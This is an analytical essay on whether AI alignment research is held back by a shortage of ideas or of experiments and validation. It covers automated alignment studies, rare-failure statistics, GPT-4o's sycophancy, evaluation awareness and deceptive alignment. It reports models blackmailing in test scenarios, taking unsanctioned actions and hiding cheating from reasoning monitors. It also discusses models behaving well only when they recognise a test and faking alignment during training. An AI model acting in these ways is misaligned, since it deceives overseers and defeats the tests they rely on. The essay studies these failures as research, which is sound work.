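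The answer also depends on whether designing tests counts as conceptual or experimental work. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, classes it as conceptual, although in practice it is closely tied to experiments and is often the hardest part of them. By that definition, the August study of ten alignment faults was partly conceptual, because someone had to choose the benchmarks before the agents could start. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, likewise thinks people still have to decide which scores are worth raising, and adds that some questions are hard to score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

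Research can also move from one category to the other. Supervision by debate was largely a theoretical proposal in 2018. Researchers can test it now because models have become good enough to debate, and shorter runs contributed little to that change.

Even an exact figure for the share of researchers' hours spent on conceptual work would not show whether conceptual or experimental work holds the field back. Conceptual work might take up 5% of those hours and still cause most of the delay if everyone else's experiments depend on an idea that nobody has had yet.

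### From philosophy to engineering

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made an early case in 2013 that alignment needs conceptual work. He described a path from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. For example, philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone can learn what causes what. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others turned part of that question into mathematics by showing when data can reveal a cause without an experiment. Engineers then wrote software that can work this out in seconds. Muehlhauser thought each part of the alignment problem was somewhere on the same path. If a problem is still at the philosophical stage, how long an experiment takes hardly matters, because nobody can state the problem precisely enough to test it.

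That path took about 250 years, measured from David Hume's *Treatise* of 1739. But other fields took the steps in a different order. Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to pump water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot founded the theory of heat engines in 1824. Engineers also built today's language models without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

Newcomen, however, could see how much water his engine pumped out of the mine. People can work ahead of theory much more easily when they can see whether they have succeeded or failed. Researchers can see whether a model resorts to blackmail in a test scenario, but they may not be able to tell success from failure when a system is more capable than they are.

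### Looking where the light is

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the field avoids its hardest problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most researchers to the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

His main explanation is selection, because researchers tend to leave problems on which progress is hard. Suppose two newcomers each get a few months' funding. One works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check. She correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. The other works on debate, produces some small but concrete results, and continues. Now suppose 100 people start on each kind of problem, and each year 80% of those on the easier one stay but only 40% of those on the harder one.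 After three years the easier problem has about 51 researchers and the harder one has about 6, even though nobody has compared which problem matters more. Fast experiments could widen the gap by giving people on the easier problem results even sooner.

Wentworth also thinks individuals flinch away from hard problems. A newcomer might notice that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would leave no reliable feedback to learn from. She sees nowhere to begin, and within seconds turns back to something easier. She justifies this later, perhaps by saying that near-term AI systems will solve the harder problem.

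Wentworth acknowledges that his argument has a large gap. He assumes the field is looking in the wrong place, and he grants that selection would draw people to easy problems even if those were the right ones. The flinching account is also hard to refute, because he expects anyone who is flinching to have a rationalisation ready. His remedy is easier to test. He thinks people with roughly the skills of a physicist a few years past a doctorate tend to see ways to approach the hard problems, so one could follow physicists who join the field and check whether other researchers later rely on their results.

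Braun describes similar incentives in *Dan Braun's Shortform* (May 2026), writing that jobs and funding are biased against ambitious safety research. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has made the kind of move Wentworth complains about. It announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks towards problems where it could measure progress by experiment.

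But Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Braun that ambition had probably made interpretability research substantially worse. He wished people had become pragmatic earlier, or had been much more careful in their claims about ambitious goals. The dispute over neurons partly supports both sides, because researchers pursued a deep question, as Wentworth would want, but relied for years on an answer they had not tested hard enough.

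### Ideas that came out of experiments

The case for experiments starts with emergent misalignment, which nobody expected despite two decades of writing about alignment. The explanation for it also came from further experiments. Carlsmith adds that people learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors with theories they could mostly check by experiment or mathematics. He agrees that superintelligence will require deep understanding, but doubts that most of that understanding has to come from research nobody can test.

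The August study collected 30 untested ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the researchers couldn't revise them. According to Chen and colleagues, on three of those seven no human idea both improved the score and left the model's general ability intact. For deception, Anthropic reports that six researchers' ideas closed 20% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while the agents' methods averaged 85% across several runs. The difference suggests that an idea often achieves little until someone has tried it and fixed what went wrong.

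New ideas were also easy to get in that study. When Chen and colleagues had agents keep only methods that another model judged novel enough, the novelty score of the winning method for reducing excessive agreement with users rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. A language model's judgment is a weak measure of novelty, but ideas don't seem scarce for faults that have good tests.

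Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who ran the weak-to-strong study, think the same is true of alignment in general. They say they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them", and they see human researchers as the limit. This is good evidence that their team has plenty to do, but weaker evidence that the field has the concepts it needs, because a long list of experiments can consist of variations on one approach. For example, a geneticist in 1900 could have listed years of worthwhile pea crosses without thinking of a gene map.

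### Tasks without a clear score

Leike's account of his team at Anthropic supports both sides. In *Alignment is not solved*, he says the team spends only a very small fraction of its alignment research time on decisions of taste, such as which experiment is worth running. Claude already writes almost all of the research code and does most of the transcript reading. Since Sonnet 3.7, Claude models have also passed the team's interview that asks job candidates for research ideas. If taste proves hard to automate, Leike would let models try many things, filter the findings, and have the most interesting ones replicated many times.

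How long a decision takes is a poor guide to how much it matters. A team can choose the wrong question in an afternoon and spend a year on it. One reader of Leike's essay doubted that taste is a separate step. Someone who writes a new program for an experiment makes dozens of small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns look interesting enough to report. The reader worried that copies of one model would all make the same subtle errors, whereas independent groups of people make different errors and can correct one another.

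Leike also reports that for a good part of 2025 the team's work on scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check unaided) focused on "hard fuzzy tasks", which are difficult and have no clear measure of success. Alignment research is itself such a task. The team made little progress and doesn't really know why. Its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it had reliable answers don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so its techniques had nothing to improve.

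In the same year, Leike's team almost eliminated blackmail in its test scenarios. Skilled people at a company with a great deal of computing power worked on both problems, and progress was much faster on the one with a clear score. This is only one comparison, and the problems differ in other ways too. If the team's guess is right, it lacked suitable test tasks. Somebody with a good idea for a test might have supplied them, but more runs or a grand theory would not have.

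*Alignment is not solved* argues that researchers have already found scores for much of the field. They can measure work on weak supervision by how much of the performance gap it recovers, the alignment of released models by automated audits, and methods for containing misbehaving models by having AI attack the safeguards. For the rest of the field, Leike suggests, researchers could write marking criteria, optimise against them, and improve them until they are hard to game. Cotton-Barratt warns that people may be better at designing training that produces aligned systems than at measuring how aligned a system is. If so, optimising for the best available score could give a worse result than following their best guess about training.

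### Whether quick feedback trains judgement

Fast experiments might also help indirectly, by giving researchers practice at judging which ideas are worth trying. Kahneman and Klein, the psychologists Malina cites on fast feedback, worked out when practice improves that kind of judgment. They expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent his career documenting the errors of intuition while Klein had studied experts whose intuition was excellent.

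Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) sets two conditions for trusting an intuition. The situation must contain cues that reliably indicate what is going on, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition, and a fifteen-year study found that experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Faster feedback would not have made distant political events predictable.

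Quick feedback can even teach people false beliefs. An early twentieth-century physician often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he was usually right because he spread the infection by not washing his hands between patients. Kahneman and Klein call such settings "wicked environments", a term they take from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. An alignment researcher could be misled in a similar way. If she believes that a training method makes models honest, she may keep adjusting it until the model passes a test for honesty. Each pass would strengthen her belief, even if the model had learned only how to pass the test.

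Kahneman and Klein also found that professionals are usually expert in some parts of their job and not in others. Auditors, for example, may judge a company's unpaid bills well but be much worse at spotting fraud. An alignment researcher who has watched hundreds of fine-tuning runs should become good at guessing how the next one will affect a benchmark. But that practice teaches the researcher little about systems more capable than any that exist, because the researcher gets no feedback about them. Nor does feeling confident about a judgment show that it is reliable. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, even after statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

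The August study suggests that judgement is uneven even where feedback is quick. Two and a half years of full-time work is about 5,000 hours, half the practice Kahneman and Klein cite for chess masters, although they add that most skills take less. Researchers who wrote down a prediction before every run would soon find out how good their judgement is. They would need to score their predictions on the test they already use separately from those on new tests and new models.

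### Mathematics in 2026

One of Soares's main examples of slow serial work was Grothendieck's mathematics. In 2026 AI changed how long hard mathematics takes. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946 (Understanding AI, *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). On October 6 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and on November 20 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counts dozens of open problems that AI, or people relying heavily on it, solved within a few months.

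OpenAI's October results were cheap as well as numerous. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost, by the paper's very rough estimate, $100 to $1,000. Only 21% were counterexamples, which a search through cases might find, and most of the others were general proofs.

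Mathematicians seldom wait for experiments, so faster experiments can't explain this speedup. AI produced the ideas themselves faster. This seriously weakens the argument that alignment must take decades because deep thinking does. If a lack of ideas is holding alignment back, AI may supply them much sooner than the history of older sciences suggests.

The 2026 results, however, drew on decades of human work, which had given AI a large stock of ideas to combine. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces a curved space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative", but they also build on papers that he and others had written. Alignment is a young field with a much smaller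 stock of ideas, though it can borrow from other fields.

The more important difference is that people can check a proof. In the October release, 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the other proofs and repaired fourteen because of mistakes. Nobody can check in this way whether a training method will keep a system honest once it is smarter than its developers. Carlsmith groups mathematics with normal science because proofs can be checked, so in his terms the 2026 results are not conceptual research. They show that AI can find deep ideas when a good test exists, but not how well it does without one.

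Before a computer can check a proof, somebody also has to state the problem exactly. Erdős left some of his problems ambiguous, so the mathematician Thomas Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each before people and AI systems tried to solve them (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In alignment, stating the problem is a large part of the conceptual work. A theorem about agents is useful only if its definition of an agent fits the AI systems that companies build.

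Faster solving has made good questions more valuable in mathematics too. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Terence Tao warns that people are using up the supply of fruitful open problems, and that researchers may stop sharing promising directions because a rumour can set off a rush of AI effort. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the 372 papers, but only if and when they understand them. A field can therefore get answers faster than its members can turn them into shared methods, which are one sign of maturity.

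### Telling a shortage of ideas from a shortage of experiments

One useful measure is the gap between when an experiment first became possible and when somebody ran it. If important experiments usually follow within weeks of the models or chips they need, the field is short of experiments, but if they come years late, it is short of ideas. Luria and Delbrück's experiment came decades late, and Cammarata's retrained image network came about six years late. Someone could calculate the gap for the fifty most-cited alignment results. The average would understate any shortage of ideas, because it leaves out experiments that nobody has thought of yet.

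Another approach is to give some randomly chosen research teams ten times as much computing power for a year. If a shortage of experiments is holding alignment back, these teams should learn more than the others about how later models behave. If they instead use the extra power to run larger versions of the studies they were already doing and learn little new, that would point to a shortage of ideas.

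Researchers who disagree about alignment could also predict the results of planned experiments. If their predictions are often wrong, they still have a lot to learn from experiments. If both sides predict the results correctly and still disagree, more experiments of the same kind won't settle their disagreement. They need an experiment whose results they predict differently, and finding one takes thought.

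The most practical test would repeat two earlier comparisons. On the seven scored faults for which people had proposed ideas, agents that started from one of those ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction. When Meta's researchers had an agent build a benchmark, a person's detailed specification made a large difference. Researchers could run the same comparison on a range of problems, from those with clear scores to fuzzy ones like those Leike's team failed to solve, and have people judge the results without knowing which agents had help. If human direction matters more as the scores get vaguer, the harder parts of alignment are short of ideas that today's agents can't supply. Stronger agents may be able to supply them, so researchers would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models.

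## What cannot be validated quickly

Researchers with plenty of ideas and computing power still have to show that their results hold outside the laboratory. That can take a long time if failures are rare, harm builds up slowly, the model can detect that it is being tested, or the system they need to test doesn't exist yet.

### Failures too rare to show up in tests

Suppose a system fails in a share p of its trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is

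(1 − p)ⁿ

If this chance is at most 5%, researchers who see n clean trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a thousand trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about 3 million. For a small failure rate p, the number of trials needed is about 3/p, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

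Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show that its own rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. More common outcomes need far fewer miles:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
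|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | about 9 weeks |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | about 4 weeks |

The last column assumes that the cars drive day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. The distances are minimums, because real cars sometimes crash. If the fleet's true death rate were the same as the human one, measuring it to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars about 400 years. A safer fleet would have to drive further, since deaths would be rarer.

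Google's 55 test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, had reached 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. That is almost the distance in the first row, but those miles were not free of deaths. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the path of another car and died. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human rate also counts deaths regardless of fault. By the same reasoning, one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

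Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to test fatal crashes separately, but its evidence on more common outcomes is strong. Waymo counts about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. Crashes with any injury were 82% less frequent. These are the company's own figures, but *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American road safety institute IIHS, reports a similar reduction of 81% over about 50 million driverless miles. A much lower death rate is therefore very plausible, though it is inferred from the data on injuries.

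Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini's point that this kind of calculation assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same. Waymo keeps changing its software and pools the miles from all versions because each version alone has too few. AI developers also replace their models every few months. A clean record for one model is some evidence about its successor, but the formula can no longer measure how strong that evidence is.

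When a failure is rare, it is also hard to tell whether a fix has worked. After Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses, the company said it had finished installing a software fix by November 17, 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that almost a year later, the American road safety regulator was still asking whether the fix worked, and had found that most of the reported incidents happened after the installation. That doesn't prove the fix failed, because Waymo probably drove more miles in that year than in all earlier years combined. If the fault had appeared in every drive, a day of driving would have been enough to tell whether the fix worked.

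### What running trials in parallel can fix

Software trials can run in parallel. If a test conversation lasts a minute, 10,000 copies of a model can complete 3 million conversations in five hours. Cars can also be tested in parallel. Waymo's fleet drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, a rate at which it would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. A large enough budget can therefore eliminate most of the waiting in the formula by paying for more trials at once.

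A budget for more trials doesn't make them resemble real use. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for incidents like the ones in its cybersecurity tests, it found no others of similar severity. The formula would then put the rate in such transcripts below 1 in 160 million. Yet in AISI's exercise, with internet access and no cyber filters, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs. The two figures are compatible because they describe different situations. If researchers test a situation unlike the one they care about, extra trials only make the estimate for the tested situation more precise.

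The formula also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If reviewers catch only a share d of failures, the number of trials needed rises to about

n ≈ 3 / (p · d)

Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents. If reviewers generally caught three quarters of such failures, researchers would need about 4/p trials instead of 3/p. If reviewers missed every failure of some type, no number of trials would reveal that type.

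Testing by repetition is least practical when a single failure would be a disaster. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that the chance of any failure in the next N uses is below 1%. The failure rate then has to be below about 0.01/N per use, which takes

3 / (0.01/N) = 300N

clean trials. The developer would have to test the system 300 times as much as people are going to use it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't show that driverless cars are safe enough, and that developers need other kinds of evidence.

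Another method is to create the dangerous situation on purpose. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Alignment researchers similarly put agents in scenarios designed to elicit blackmail. If a failure is a thousand times more likely in the scenario than in ordinary use, researchers need only a thousandth as many trials to see it. But they have to know which situations to build and how the failure rate in the scenario relates to the rate in real use.

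### An update that passed its tests

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

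OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the good results from the automated tests and the user trial.

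OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. But the failure was mainly that OpenAI hadn't measured sycophancy before release. A test for it can run in minutes, and OpenAI said after the rollback that it was adding one to its release process. People exposed the problem about two days after the update reached the public. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so releasing the update was in effect a fast and very large experiment in which users bore the risk.

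Those few days could not show what months of flattery do to a person.

### Effects that build up over months

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) uses the term "longitudinal effects" for effects of chatbots that appear or grow only with prolonged use, which might include emotional dependence, weaker skills or gradual shifts in beliefs. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, found several effects that changed with the number of sessions in every experimental group. For example, users felt closer to the model over time and told it more about themselves, which a single-session test would not have shown.

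Most experiments have been short. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier studies that lasted from three to twelve weeks. In the three-week study, participants talked to the chatbot for 35 minutes in total.

Even a well-known randomised study has been hard to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned people to different ways of using a chatbot for four weeks. They first reported that participants in all groups became less lonely but socialised less and grew more dependent on the chatbot. Every participant used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could have caused the changes in loneliness and socialising. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), the updated version of the study found no significant effect of the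 assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but unhappy people may use chatbots more.

Longer studies can lose participants and still leave the cause unclear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with other people. But only 439 users answered the second survey about a year later, and the 63% who didn't may have been doing better or worse than those who did. The researchers also didn't randomly assign who kept using the service, so the link may not be causal.

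*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed up on participants in a five-week experiment from 2024 to see what predicted problematic use a year later. The last survey was in August 2025, and the paper appeared in November 2026. Analysis and publication therefore took longer than the year between surveys, and meanwhile AI companies had released several new generations of models.

A company with a very large number of users could shorten part of the wait. Suppose a harm grows by an amount β each week, differs between people with a standard deviation σ, and the company compares two random groups of n users. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it has to wait about

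t = 2.8 · (σ/β) · √(2/n)

weeks. If the harm grows by a hundredth of a standard deviation per week, groups of 500 users reveal it in about 18 weeks and groups of 50,000 in less than two. A hundred times as many users shorten the wait tenfold. But the company has to measure the harm itself and not just satisfaction, and an early difference doesn't show whether the effect will continue to grow. Nor will any number of users reveal in the first month a harm that begins after a year.

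Another way to save time is to find an early sign that predicts later harm, as blood pressure predicts strokes. Establishing the link requires at least one slow study. After that, developers could check new models for the sign within days, but the link may no longer hold if models or their users change too much.

Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) gives leaded petrol as a case where the wait was much longer. The lead made engines run more smoothly, and on Wentworth's account a laboratory test of the fuel would not have revealed the harm. The harm became clear only after decades of widespread use, and by then the lead had made people less intelligent and more aggressive. The example also shows that existing knowledge can sometimes justify caution before anyone has measured the long-term effects. Physicians already knew that lead was poisonous, and some scientists warned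 about the fuel in the 1920s, soon after it went on sale.

### Tests that a model recognises

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Let a be the share of tests the model recognises, r its rate of misbehaviour in those tests, and u its rate when it suspects nothing. The measured rate is then

m = a·r + (1 − a)·u

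In the worst case, the model never misbehaves in a test it recognises, so r is zero and the true rate is m/(1 − a). If researchers measure misbehaviour in 1% of tests, the true rate would be 2% if the model recognises half the tests and 20% if it recognises 95%. A model that recognises every test could pass all 3 million trials in the earlier example and still misbehave often in real use.

However, a high rate of awareness doesn't prove that the results are wrong, because a model may suspect a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. In that case r equals u and the measurement is accurate. When Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed. To find out how much awareness matters, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes.

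Leike's team tried to estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its results by suppressing the internal activity associated with that awareness and repeating the test. For Claude Opus 4.5, the team also found a set of training data that was causing much of the awareness and removed it. *Alignment is not solved* reports that the final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike's best guess is that awareness has a fairly minor effect on Anthropic's results compared with the improvement in alignment, though he says this may not be true of other companies' models.

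That is good evidence that researchers can study and reduce the problem with quick experiments. But it concerns a model released in November 2025, and a guess about one model is weak support for trusting tests of later models. AISI and Anthropic disagree about those later models.

Max Harms, who has proposed training AI above all to accept correction and shutdown, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) that behaviour is still evidence of what a system wants. Someone who sees a beaver building a dam might guess that it wants to stop the sound of running water, and could check by playing that sound through a speaker. The beaver doesn't know it is in an experiment, but an AI might, so Harms suggests trying to convince the AI that nobody is watching. He concedes that some signs of the test will remain.

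In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, proposes testing models on records of real high-stakes use, such as research work inside AI companies. Hubinger warns that models will probably learn to recognise even these tests, because past records differ from what a deployed model would see. Hubinger puts more hope in interpretability, because a more capable model can act aligned more convincingly, but it isn't clear that it can also get better at not thinking about how it is acting.

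### Faults that trial and error conceals

In a 2022 essay, Wentworth argues that people should concentrate on problems they can't find by trial and error, because they will probably fix the ones they can. Wentworth mentions two well-known ways trial and error can fail, a sudden jump in capability and an AI that deliberately deceives its developers, but says several less dramatic ones are at least as robust.

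In one of Wentworth's examples, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop the program from reporting errors, so it now fails silently. Wentworth thinks training on human feedback has a similar effect on AI. It probably fixes some problems in the short term, but it also rewards the model for behaviour whose faults people overlook, which makes the remaining problems much harder to see. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

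There is some evidence of this. In one study, penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning merely hid its cheating. The thumbs-up reward in GPT-4o likewise favoured answers that people liked over answers that were good for them. But such training can't only hide faults, because in the August study of ten alignment faults, models also improved on benchmarks that the agents had never used. A new test can reveal a hidden fault, but only if someone thinks to create that test.

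Wentworth's next example is about questions that nobody thinks to ask. Someone has an AI design a cheap fusion generator to build in a garage. It works perfectly, so the owner publishes the plans without asking whether the design could become a bomb. More tests of the generator as a source of power would not have answered that question. Emergent misalignment was also an unasked question until February 2025, but an unrelated experiment happened to reveal the answer. Wentworth accepts that this sometimes happens, but the essay is about failures that don't occur in testing at all.

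An AI could suggest the missing question, but people may not be able to judge its answer. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One adviser says the powder will explode, and another says the process is a ritual for seeing distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell who is right, and to test their claims he would have to mix explosives from a stranger's recipe.

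The essay also quotes Christiano on goals that nobody can easily measure. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether voting for Alice would lead to a society he'd want, because Bob's agreement doesn't prove that the help was good.

Harms wrote in reply to Wentworth, and the two agree on more than the titles of their essays suggest. Both expect that building a superintelligence by trial and error would probably fail. Wentworth is sure that it would, while Harms thinks a careful group might succeed. Harms imagines an AI equivalent to a thousand fast and very clever people, trained to report its own faults to a wise supervisor and surrounded by people looking for flaws. Harms puts the chance of disaster at 25% from a jump in capability, 50% from deception and 70% from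 confusion about the goal. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

These are intuitions, and Harms describes the calculation as thinking out loud. A critic commenting on the essay objected that the setup assumes too much, because training can reward an AI for sounding as if it has searched its own mind for faults but can't directly reward the search. The critic also held that people who replace something hard to measure with something easy usually end up measuring something else entirely. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, since blood pressure does predict strokes. But physicians could confirm that link by waiting to see who had strokes, and nobody can yet do the same with the failures of a superintelligence.

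### Hard cases that have not arrived

Leike's results on current models are encouraging, and Hubinger agrees that most of those models are pretty well aligned. But Hubinger is still very worried, because he thinks researchers have so far faced only easy versions of the problem. He would expect them to succeed if alignment only required training away bad behaviour that people can easily detect.

Like Leike, Hubinger thinks supervision is easy only while people can read and judge what a model has done. Once they can't, they will lose the reliable answers that every quick fix so far has depended on.

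The misaligned models that researchers have found were also easy to catch, because they wrote down their bad intentions and misbehaved in invented scenarios. Hubinger thinks such models partly imitate AI villains from fiction, which would explain the theatrical blackmail. A more capable model might instead imitate how it thinks a real superintelligence would behave. If that imitation were misaligned, it might hide its misalignment much better.

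Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks. A company might train an AI to run a business for months and reward it for the profit. That would favour systems that plan far ahead, gather resources and protect themselves. If such a system had the wrong goals, it would have a reason to act aligned during training to keep those goals from being changed. Its results would look good, so training would not push it to become better aligned.

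In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance that training on long tasks would become a catastrophic problem at 20–25%. He gave 10–15% to the accidental selection of misaligned characters, and 5–10% to pre-training producing a misaligned AI by itself. By late 2025 he had lowered the pre-training estimate to 1–5%, because much larger models had come out of pre-training without showing the problem. Waiting had therefore provided evidence on one of the three risks, but little on long tasks, because companies had not yet done much of that training.

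The cybersecurity incidents of 2026 came somewhat closer to the hard cases, because the runs were long and one break-in went unnoticed for months. But once people read the transcripts, they could tell that the agents had done something wrong.

### Practice on weaker systems

Researchers can train a small model to have a dangerous failure instead of waiting for one to appear naturally. They call this a model organism. Because they put the fault there, they know what a correct diagnosis looks like, and they can quickly try many ways of finding or removing it. Hubinger particularly wants more of this work on long tasks. He expects that the best evidence for a training method will eventually come from careful trials on such models, followed by a real run that has to succeed the first time.

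Some failures already found in weaker systems also occur in stronger ones. Emergent misalignment, for example, appears in very small models as well as in GPT-4o. But an artificial fault may be easier to remove than one that arises by itself. Methods can also fail to transfer, as one weak-to-strong method did on a production model. Success on model organisms makes a method more credible, but how much more depends on how similar the artificial fault is to the real one.

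On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares use the history of astronomy to argue that indirect evidence like this would not be enough. By the year 500, scholars had settled on the theory that the Sun goes round the Earth. Later scholars largely rejected Copernicus's alternative until Galileo's telescope showed moons circling Jupiter. Scientists often agree on a wrong theory until the evidence becomes impossible to ignore. With superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, that evidence would be a hostile AI taking over the planet, and nobody would survive to correct the theory.

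The example supports both sides. Astronomers with the wrong theory predicted the positions of the planets fairly well for centuries, so success on familiar cases didn't show that the theory was right. Yet Galileo corrected them by observing Jupiter and its moons, a small and harmless model of a larger system that nobody could view from outside. People who hope to learn about superintelligence from weaker AI are looking for a similar model.

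Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time a failure would be irreversible. But he objects that Yudkowsky tends to conflate this with the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then, which Christiano rejects. A surgeon's first operation on a patient also has to succeed, but the surgeon still benefits from years of practice. Christiano thinks researchers can learn a great deal from small models of alignment failures and from trying to meet standards of interpretability that no one can meet yet.

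There may also be no single critical try. If AI becomes more powerful in many small steps, each new model is a test of methods developed on the last. Such a record builds up slowly, because it grows by one case per generation. Suppose ten generations in a row avoid a catastrophic failure. With so few trials the 3/p shortcut is inaccurate, but the exact formula gives

p < 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

Even if every generation carried the same risk, ten successes in a row would only rule out a failure rate above about one in four per generation. Developers who want more confidence than that before the eleventh generation have to get it by understanding why the methods worked.

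Christiano thinks the greater difficulty is how institutions behave. When a bridge falls down, its builders have to find out why, but nobody has to act on a failure in a small test model. People can disagree about whether the failure is a fair analogy for more powerful systems, so a company can go ahead and build those systems while they disagree.
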